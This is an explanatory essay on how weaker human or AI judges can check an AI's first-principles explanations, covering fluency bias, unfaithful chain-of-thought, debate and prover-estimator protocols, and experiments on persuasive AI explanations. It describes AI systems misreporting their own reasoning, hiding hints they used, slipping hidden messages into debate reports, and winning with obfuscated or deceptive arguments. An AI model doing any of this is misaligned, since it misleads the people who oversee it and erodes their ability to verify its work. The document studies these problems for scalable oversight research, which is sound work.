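# Can an AI's first-principles explanation be checked independently by judges whom fluent reasoning may persuade?

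## What it means to check an AI's explanation

A first-principles explanation derives a conclusion step by step from stated basic premises, without appealing to authority or to how similar cases turned out. In mathematics the premises are axioms, or theorems that rest on them. In physics a calculation is "from first principles" when it starts from established laws and fits no parameters to data. Large language models now produce such explanations on request, in subjects from school arithmetic to research mathematics. The judge who must accept or reject an explanation is a person or sometimes another model, and often knows less about the subject than the system that wrote it.

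Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, a page from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog, describes a hard version of this problem. A user with little time and a minimal grasp of a complicated field must rely on experts who care neither about the user nor about the truth. The user controls only what the experts are rewarded for. Christiano treats these experts as a stand-in for AI systems that developers have trained to produce compelling explanations, and asks whether the user could still decide nearly as well as experts who did care. The answer depends largely on what the user can check, because the experts face no penalty for a false acceptance, meaning approval of a wrong conclusion or an invalid argument, unless someone notices it.

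### Three claims in one explanation

Anyone who offers a first-principles explanation claims that its conclusion is true, that its argument is valid, and that a reader who follows the argument will understand why the conclusion is true. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. A valid argument can therefore have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false, and a true conclusion doesn't show that the argument for it is valid.

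*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a short example of a true conclusion reached by a bad argument. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The faulty proof lists the roots of p as −1 (twice) and 1 (once). It then factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that p(x) ≥ 0 because both factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1.

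The proof reads like a textbook and the theorem is true. However, the double root is 1, not −1, as grouping the terms shows:

x³ − x² − x + 1 = x²(x − 1) − (x − 1) = (x² − 1)(x − 1) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

A square is never negative, and x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1, so the theorem follows.

A judge who has forgotten how to factor a cubic can still catch the error by substituting a number for x. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the faulty form gives (−1)(1)² = −1, so the two cannot be the same polynomial. Any number except 1 and −1 exposes the mistake, because the two expressions differ by 2(1 − x²). A judge who tried only those two numbers, which are the roots named in the proof, would miss it.

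The faulty proof also contains a false statement about signs, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. If the wrong factorisation were right, it would refute the theorem, because it is negative for every x strictly between −1 and 1. The proof gets from the wrong formula to the right conclusion only through the false statement about signs. None of this counts against the theorem, because it is a fallacy to infer that a conclusion is false from a bad argument for it.

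A reader can check that a proof is valid without understanding why the result is true. The correct factorisation shows why. Its squared factor makes the curve touch zero at x = 1 without crossing it, and the other factor changes sign only at −1, which is why the theorem needs the condition x ≥ −1. Calculus gives an equally valid proof. The curve turns at x = −1/3, where p is 32/27, and at x = 1, where p is 0. Since p(−1) is also 0 and the curve rises after x = 1, p is never negative when x ≥ −1. A reader can accept every step of the calculus proof and still think the two zeros are a coincidence. Mathematicians recognise this difference, and the philosopher William D’Alessandro has examined what separates proofs that explain a result from proofs that only establish it.

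AI has made that distinction a practical problem. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reports that sites that collect mathematical problems, such as the Erdős problems database, already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to vouch for them, and in several cases the people who submitted them have said they are not qualified to do so. Tao would consider a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even after formal verification. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes one way such proofs could arise, in which a machine works through a huge number of cases faster than people can and establishes the fact without revealing any principle behind it.

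Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further. They hold that formal correctness, in the sense that someone could translate the proof into a formal system, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics, and they point to incorrect attempts that were exceptionally valuable. They are arguing against what philosophers call the Standard View. On Jeremy Avigad's version of it, to judge an ordinary proof correct is in effect to judge that a formal derivation exists. The two sides disagree about what makes a proof valuable, but by less than it seems, because Avigad also allows that mathematicians want more from proofs than justification. A judge doesn't need to resolve this disagreement, but does need to settle which of the three claims is being tested, because a check on one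 may provide little evidence about the others.

### What makes a check independent

A check is independent when its result does not depend on the explanation's wording or on trust in the system that wrote it. For example, substituting x = 0 into the polynomial gives 1 no matter who wrote the proof or how well they wrote it. Rereading the proof and finding that it flows is not an independent check, nor is asking the same model whether it is sure.

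Weatherall and Wolfson cite a related standard for proofs, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's "transferability", which requires that a relevant expert become convinced just by considering the steps. Tao makes a similar point about formally verified proofs, whose correctness no longer rests on the author's reputation or diligence. Easwaran's standard is hard to apply here because it assumes an expert. A judge who lacks the expertise needs a test they can carry out, or something to rely on other than the author.

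Five kinds of check are available.

The judge can work out an answer without using the explanation, then compare it with the AI's. Agreement supports the conclusion but does not test the written argument, and a judge who could redo all the work would have less need of an explanation.

The judge can test individual steps, as substituting x = 0 tests the factorisation. This gives direct evidence of whether the argument is valid, but in a long argument the judge may not know which step to test.

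The judge can hear from an opponent, who may be a second expert or model with a reason to attack the explanation. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. If the opponent suggests trying x = 0, the judge has only one calculation to do, but still has to do it because the opponent may be wrong too.

A person or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker accepts the proof only if every step follows by its rules. Acceptance establishes the formal theorem, but it doesn't show that the original prose proof is correct. For example, a chatbot asked to translate the faulty polynomial proof into Lean instead returned a correct proof with the right roots.

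Finally, the judge can use the explanation to predict the result in a case it does not mention, then check that case directly. The correct factorisation gives p(−2) = (−3)²(−1) = −9, which matches the original polynomial, while the faulty one gives −3. A reader who can make such predictions unaided also shows some understanding.

### Why fluency, length and confidence tempt a weaker judge

All of these checks take time or skill, but even a judge who cannot follow the algebra can see that the prose is clear, thorough and confidently written. It was reasonable to judge human authors by these qualities, since writing a clear and detailed argument usually required some knowledge of the subject. According to *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), fluency could separate informed writers from uninformed ones while it took effort to produce, and generative AI has reduced that effort to almost nothing. Readers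 may still treat fluent text as if it had taken that effort.

The tendency is much older than language models. *Processing of veracity cues* recounts an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people read true and false statements in black or yellow print on a white background. They judged the hard-to-read yellow statements true at about chance level, but judged the black ones true more often than chance, whether or not they were true. Ink colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so the ease of reading must have made people more likely to believe the black statements.

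Studies of AI text have found similar results. Users in *Beyond "Made with AI"* gave fluent fabrications a mean score of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. This gives no sign that users favoured the truth, though it doesn't show that people cannot tell the two apart. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) became worse at recognising errors as the answers grew more plausible and fluent.

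Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test of length and confidence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, with the model's explanation as their main evidence. In part of the study, they varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Surer wording and greater length both raised people's confidence in the answers, but the extra length did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers measured this ability by how often a person rated a correct answer higher than an incorrect one, where guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

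That study tested GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and most participants had no special knowledge of the questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems or expert readers. However, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the analysis included only explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability of being right. Expressed confidence can therefore be useful if someone has tied it to a measured quantity, but a judge cannot tell from the text alone whether anyone has.

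In mathematics, length is a particularly poor guide. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI-written proofs are verbose and keep returning to local details. Tao finds that they often linger on trivialities and pass quickly over the most novel part of the argument. He is also wary of polish, because a human author who struggled with a step tends to leave a trace, perhaps an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that shows readers where to slow down. In an over-polished proof, routine and hard steps look equally easy, so a judge with time to test only three steps out of fifty loses a good clue about which three to pick.

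A judge's feeling of having understood an explanation may also be unreliable. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how a model would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Whether the explanation describes the model's own reasoning

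Many models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reports what influenced the answer, but often it does not. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example. Researchers looked inside the company's model Claude while it added 36 and 59, and found two computations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

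That answer is wrong about what happened inside the model, but it is a good argument that 36 + 59 = 95, and anyone can confirm it by hand. In general, a judge can check a first-principles explanation as a written argument whether or not it reports how the model found its answer, just as a referee can check a proof without knowing how the mathematician thought of it.

The faithfulness of these reports varies widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 reasoning models and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the answer. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of the answer text, so a judge who sees only the final answer may get a less candid account. These percentages are uncertain,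 because different ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. Models can also give unfaithful explanations without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which a model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and a judge can tell that at least one of those answers is wrong without looking inside the model.

Even a faithful-looking text may not show which steps mattered to the model. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by restarting the model many times from just before and just after the step, and comparing how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model checked itself in two remarks that read much alike. The first did not change the probability of that answer, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about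 52% to about 94%. Capable language models that tried to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the measurements would have allowed. Importance in this sense differs from logical importance, because a step may have no effect on the model's answer and still be necessary to the written proof.

Faithfulness does matter when the judge wants to know about the model as well as the conclusion. Claude's account describes carrying the 1, but Claude did not use that method. A reader therefore can't infer that Claude will be reliable on longer sums from the fact that the school method is.

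## What theory says a weaker judge can verify

A judge who cannot redo the work behind an explanation has to hope that checking it takes less ability than producing it. Paul Christiano has argued that in nearly every field of practical research and development, people find it far easier to check work than to do it. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks this impression comes from looking at problems whose answers happen to be easy to check. As a counterexample, he notes that it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops.

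Wentworth's example is a good reason not to accept arbitrary programs, but a judge can demand a proof that a program stops and reject any program without one. The judge will then reject some programs that do stop, because the shortest proof may be too long to read. So it matters which true conclusions have an explanation that a weak judge can check, and what help the judge needs. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much work a problem takes, gives exact answers for idealised judges.

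### Interactive proofs

Complexity theorists model a weak judge as a computer with limited time. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such a computer can answer alone in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that the computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a filled-in sudoku grid certifies that the puzzle has a solution. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares P to tasks that a person can demonstrate and NP to tasks that a person can only judge, such as a robot's backflip. A judge who reads a short explanation and checks it alone can settle questions in NP.

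A judge who can also ask random questions can verify much more. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a weak verifier who does not trust it. For example, the faulty factorisation of x³ − x² − x + 1 equals the original expression only at 1 and −1, so a verifier who compares the two at a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 has one chance in 1,000 of missing the error. The prover cannot prepare for the test, because the verifier picks the number only after seeing the formula.

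The same trick can check an enormous sum. Suppose the prover claims to have added up a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. The verifier asks for the sum with one variable left open, which is a polynomial in that variable, and checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. The verifier then sets that variable to a random value and repeats the process on the smaller sum that results. If the claimed total was false, the prover must send a wrong polynomial to pass the check, and that polynomial will almost certainly be wrong at the random value too. This leaves the prover with another false claim in each round until no variables remain. The verifier then evaluates the original polynomial once, at the random values chosen, and finds that the result doesn't match the prover's last claim.

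Adi Shamir used this method to prove that IP = PSPACE, which means that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The verifier only does arithmetic, so persuasive wording can't affect its verdict.

A human judge cannot easily take the verifier's place, because the last step evaluates a formula at an arbitrary number such as 617, and nobody has a formula for human judgment. People can answer questions, but there is no further rule to inspect, so theorists treat their judgment as a "black box". Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that query a black box. They show that efficient checking becomes possible again if two provers compete.

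### Debate between equal opponents

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two AI systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. If one system, Alice, recommends Alaska for a holiday, the other, Bob, can answer that Bali is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument that the two sides chose to pursue, not a full comparison of the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical matter.

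"AI safety via debate" proves that, in an idealised debate, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when both debaters play perfectly over a polynomial number of turns.

A weaker judge can check a long derivation by letting an opponent choose where to look. Suppose Alice presents a derivation of 1,024 steps, one of them false, and states the result she had reached after step 512. Her opponent, Bob, says the flaw is in the first half if that result is wrong and in the second half if it is right. Alice then states her result at the middle of the half he chose, and they repeat the process. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after ten rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. A derivation of a million steps would take twenty rounds.

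The judge may not even need to know the vocabulary. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. One of them then denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the denial contradicts what the debater already agreed to. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

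The theorem rules that out by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a good reply, and that the judge is a fixed algorithm chosen to suit the problem. A judge swayed by rhetoric also follows some rule, so the game still has a best strategy, but that strategy may now be to mislead. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by their prior beliefs instead of its logic. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical manipulation moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

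### Obfuscated arguments

Even with a perfect judge, the ten-round search works only if Bob can always say which half holds the flaw. In an obfuscated argument he can't, because all 1,024 steps look equally plausible to him even though he knows the conclusion is wrong. If he guesses, he has an even chance of being right in each round and one chance in 1,024 in all ten. The other 1,023 times, the judge examines a correct step and awards the debate to Alice.

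Someone can know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake, and number theory has simple examples. If p is a prime other than 2, dividing 2 to the power p − 1 by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, 2¹⁴ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of this idea, works quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long, whose factors nobody knows how to find efficiently.

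*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how a dishonest debater could win because her opponent can't locate the error. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from the Miller–Rabin test that she is wrong, but to say which interval claim is false he would have to find a factor. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she can win without being any more capable than Bob.

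A judge who could run the test could reject Alice's conclusion without looking at the intervals. Often an opponent has no such simple test to offer. An expert may recognise a wrong answer from years of experience that the judge lacks. The judge also can't let Bob win just because he insists there must be an error somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say that about any long, correct argument.

Beth Barnes and Christiano identified the problem in 2020 while testing rules for debates between people. The debaters argued over conceptual physics questions and knew more physics than the judges. At first, debaters with the wrong answer could exploit vague terms and change what they meant when challenged. Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination, which holds debaters to the meaning they gave a term earlier. But debaters on the wrong side could still build long, complicated chains of argument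 that the other side could not rebut simply and concisely, according to the summary in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Nobody had designed this strategy, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems trained to win debates may come to use it in some settings.

One remedy is to make Alice write out every step of her argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, an honest debater can win using a polynomial number of computation steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. If the full derivation has 1,024 written steps, Bob can check them all and the judge has to rule on only one. But someone must write the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, which rules out arguments too long to write.

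This protocol also works when the judge's answers vary by chance, as long as each question has a fixed probability of a "yes" and small changes in those probabilities don't greatly alter the result. The first condition fails if a debater can raise the probability by rewording the question.

Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can influence what else the judge believes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied the protocol with random answers, in which a debater reports a probability at every step and the rules tolerate small inaccuracies. The debater can push each report slightly up or down to convey something unrelated to the question, and still win. The amount of information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose comparing reports across several rounds to catch a persistent bias, which limits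 this particular strategy but doesn't rule out hidden messages in the transcript. A debate might therefore reach the right conclusion and still give a reader who wants to understand the subject a distorted understanding of it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues look for a way to let Bob, the estimator, express doubt without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into parts. Bob only assigns probabilities to them, and Alice chooses which part to debate next.

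Suppose that Bob has given the current claim a 90% chance of being true. One round then goes as follows:

1. Alice states whether 90% is too high, too low or about right. She picks "too high".
2. She splits the claim into two subclaims, both of which must be true for the claim to hold.
3. Bob gives each subclaim an 80% chance and treats them as independent, which gives the whole claim a 64% chance.
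4. This is 26 points below his earlier figure, in the direction that Alice predicted. On average she gains 0.26, multiplied by a weight for the round, and Bob loses the same amount. If she had picked "too low", she would have lost it.
5. Alice picks the subclaim whose 80% she thinks is furthest from the truth, and it becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces Bob's new estimate. The weights grow each round, so if Alice has been honest, catching Bob late makes up for whatever she lost earlier.

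Alice now gains very little from obfuscation. Suppose she splits a false claim into eight parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can answer that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then gives each part a 7/8 chance of being true and the whole claim no chance, which matches what he said before. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is wrong by only 1/8. If she does the same in the next round, his error falls to 1/64.

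But Bob can give the same answer to an honest Alice. If all eight parts are true and he insists that one of them is false, each of his estimates is again wrong by only 1/8, although his verdict on the whole claim is completely wrong. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A low ρ means small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole.

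Suppose a claim about a drug depends on most of 60 studies supporting it, and 40 do. At least ten of those 40 would have to be wrong for the claim to lose its majority. Someone who picks ten of the 40 at random and declares them wrong will always overturn the claim, and each study has a 1/4 chance of being picked, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all eight of its parts to be true, declaring one part wrong at random is enough to overturn it. Each part then has a 1/8 chance of being picked, so ρ is 8.

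If Alice is honest and has a stable argument, and can answer for every part of it, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. If she answers only half of all questions correctly, some strategy lets Bob limit her average payoff to half that amount plus a small margin. Without stability, false arguments still lose on average, but true ones do too.

This guarantee is weaker than the PSPACE theorem in several ways. It holds on average over a set of questions, so the judge may still be misled about a particular one. It also says only that, for a given strategy of Alice's, there exists a Bob who does well against it. The proof constructs this Bob by a procedure that would need the true answers, so in practice developers would have to hope that training finds him. The bound on Bob's work also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. For ten parts that factor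 exceeds a billion, so each split must have few parts.

The theorem assumes that the judge correctly answers the one small question that remains at the end. This leaves less room for persuasion than a free-ranging debate, because the judge does not rule on the whole exchange. But Alice writes the final question and chooses the path to it. If the question's wording misleads the judge, the error occurs in the most heavily weighted round.

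An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers, now co-authors, found the error and repaired the proof with the definition above.

### Why derivations are the hardest case

In October 2026, the same three researchers and one of their co-authors published a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice breaks the claim into parts and states whether each is true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a part at random to debate further.

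Bob doesn't need to know which parts are false. In the example of the 60 studies, Alice claims that 40 support the drug. If in fact no majority does, at least ten of her 40 claims are false, so a claim picked at random has at least a one-in-four chance of being false. If she claimed only 31, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 31 to find it, so he would object to the argument itself.

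This test relies on a measure called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Bob gives each part a weight so that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 40 supporting studies out of 60, a weight of 1/10 on each of the 40 is enough, and ρ is 4. If the claim is false and Bob picks a part with probability proportional to its weight, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, each run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. An argument with three levels, each built like the 60 studies, contains 216,000 final questions, but a single run catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/64.

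This holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees neither. Bob's random choice also prevents Alice from steering the judge to the part where she would be most persuasive. But she still words every part, and the theorem still requires the judge to answer the final question correctly.

Theory offers less assurance for a first-principles explanation, because a derivation in which every step is necessary is as sensitive as an argument can be. If Alice splits 1,024 steps in half ten times, ρ is 2 at each level. The chance of catching her in one run is then 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024, the same as Bob's chance when he guessed.

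Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better. Under their bound, the judge and an honest Bob must together test at least 1,004 of the 1,024 steps for the judge to be right about such a derivation 99% of the time.

That bound assumes nobody can guess whether a step is true before asking about it. But a physicist reading a real derivation knows where such arguments tend to go wrong and will look there first, though experiments would have to show how often this works. In formal mathematics the rule behind each step is explicit, so a proof checker such as Lean can check all 1,024 steps with little computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An explanation in physics or economics usually contains both kinds of claim, and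 someone still has to judge whether its premises and equations describe the real situation.

### When the debaters have to learn the judge

The results so far describe the outcome of a debate once the debaters know how the judge will rule. In training, they have to learn this from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that this learning problem is the more important one. They doubt that any physical AI will solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE, and expect its advantage over people to come from facts it has learned about the world.

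In this model, each round brings a new question. One debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge announces which answer the exchange supports. The debaters see this verdict but never the correct answer. They know a set of possible judges that includes the real one, and must learn from the verdicts which answers are right.

Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which opposing debaters cannot learn at all, while debaters who cooperate to get the most out of the judge make only a fixed number of mistakes. Opposition can therefore work well in a single debate without being a good arrangement for training. But the cooperating debaters in the model share the goal of finding the right answer, so the result doesn't show that cooperation is safe.

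The same work shows that a fallible judge's errors can multiply. For any fixed number d greater than 1, there are problems on which the best debaters make d mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge rules wrongly in k rounds. If d is 10, for example, 100 wrong rulings could lead to roughly 1,000 wrong answers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels apart from k corrupted ones, mistakes grow only slightly faster than k, so the learner's error rate approaches the rate of bad labels. In debate, the error rate may never approach the rate of wrong rulings.

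These are worst cases built for a proof, and they give no estimate for any real training run. In the model, a verdict won by rhetoric counts as one of the k bad rounds, but k will not stay small if debaters learn which rhetoric works.

### Judges who make systematic errors

Random errors are fairly easy to correct. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of nine judges is right about 98% of the time. But if all nine share a misconception, they give the same wrong answer, and a debater who knows about the misconception can exploit it.

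Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, replaces the perfect judge with one who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some stated distribution. Because nobody knows where the errors are, he lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, tamper with some of the judge's answers, and Alice has to find an argument that survives this. Long derivations do badly here too. If ε is 1%, a judge could be wrong about ten of 1,024 steps, and changing the answer on one necessary step can defeat a valid argument.

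Persuasion could also undermine the assumption. A judge may be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions and still be wrong about most of the questions that a skilled debater chooses to ask. The limit on the judge's errors has to apply to the questions that come up in debates, which depend on what the debaters have learned to exploit. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε.

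Irving thinks bias can cause problems even before the rules of debate apply. He describes debate as a shortcut for a much larger evaluation in which people would examine every branch of the argument. Whether that full evaluation would still be safe if it contained small errors is a separate question from whether training for debate leads to the same result. If people are systematically biased, the full evaluation may go wrong, and a debate that matched it would reproduce the mistake. His example is using AI to automate safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

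Another approach is to model the judge's false beliefs. If a person approves an answer because they wrongly think the AI ran a calculation, anyone who knows this can discount the approval. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a formal account of when such a correction recovers what the person values and when it leaves those values ambiguous. The method can work with a judge who is open to persuasion, provided there is a good enough description of the false beliefs that persuasion produces. The paper also proposes a way to use a less exact description.

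Theory alone cannot supply that description, or a value for ε. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have paid far too little attention to the human judgments that AI training depends on. It proposes a research programme on five weaknesses of human supervision, but offers no theorem about judges who err. Two of the weaknesses bear directly on the theorems here. People's judgments are biased and change with context, and people can verify only what their expertise allows. The debate theorems assume the judge is a fixed black box, and a judge whose answer changes with context breaks that assumption even if every debater tells the truth.

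## Experiments in which people judge an AI's explanation alone

The theorems on debate take the judge's error rate as given, so experiments have to measure it. In the simplest experiments, a person sees a question, an AI's answer and usually an explanation, then decides whether to accept the answer without hearing from an opposing debater. The researchers know which answers are right, so they can count how often people accept wrong ones.

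The number of wrong answers people accept means little without the number of correct answers they accept. A judge who rejects everything accepts no wrong answers, and an explanation that makes people accept more answers, both correct and wrong, has persuaded them without helping them judge.

### Whether explanations help people tell right from wrong

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report the experiment closest to a test of first-principles derivations. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high-school graduates, who knew the basics but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. The five groups of 25 people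 differed only in what they saw with each answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures are slightly more favorable to one-sided explanations than their conclusion, which is that such explanations persuade without informing. The argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4. People reached correct verdicts 60.4% of the time with either full reasoning or two-sided arguments, and 53.8% of the time with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues also report that explanations increased "false trust", defined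 as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but by that definition false trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation.

Two-sided arguments produced the fewest false acceptances, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily account for differences of 4 or 7 points. The more secure finding is that people in every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

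People judged the model's answers less accurately when they said its full reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said the reasoning hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

A model may contain better information about its likely errors than its explanation conveys. Steyvers and colleagues also compared how well people and the models' internal probabilities for their own answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, people who read ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model's answer was right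 in 39%.

### How explanations make wrong answers persuasive

An explanation always comes with a verdict, and people may be following only the verdict. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. Their 589 participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise their ratings, which produced 11,780 observations. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

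A wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this comparison, and the difference may partly result from the limits of the rating scale. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can raise that rating by only one point but lower it by three, so an honest explanation can change it less than a deceptive one can.

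The experiment also tested whether people notice bad logic. An explanation counted as valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was correct. For example, even if vaccine factories emit greenhouse gases, that does not establish that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. When the AI argued that false headlines were true, invalid explanations produced ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones. When it argued that true headlines were false, validity made no significant difference.

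Two traits that might seem protective did not help people resist deceptive explanations either. People who scored well on a test of resisting their first, intuitive answer were no less affected. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation, but they rated their knowledge after reading it, so the explanation may have made them feel better informed.

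For *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) instructed language models to argue for the second-best answers to 500 commonsense questions. They asked crowdworkers how convincing each answer was before and after reading the argument. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

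These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the "before" ratings differ between models by up to 0.78 points, more than the largest effect. People gave those ratings before reading the explanation, so which model wrote it should not matter. Some second-best answers are also not clearly wrong. For example, a model defended "trouble" as the answer to a question about what the government sometimes has too much of.

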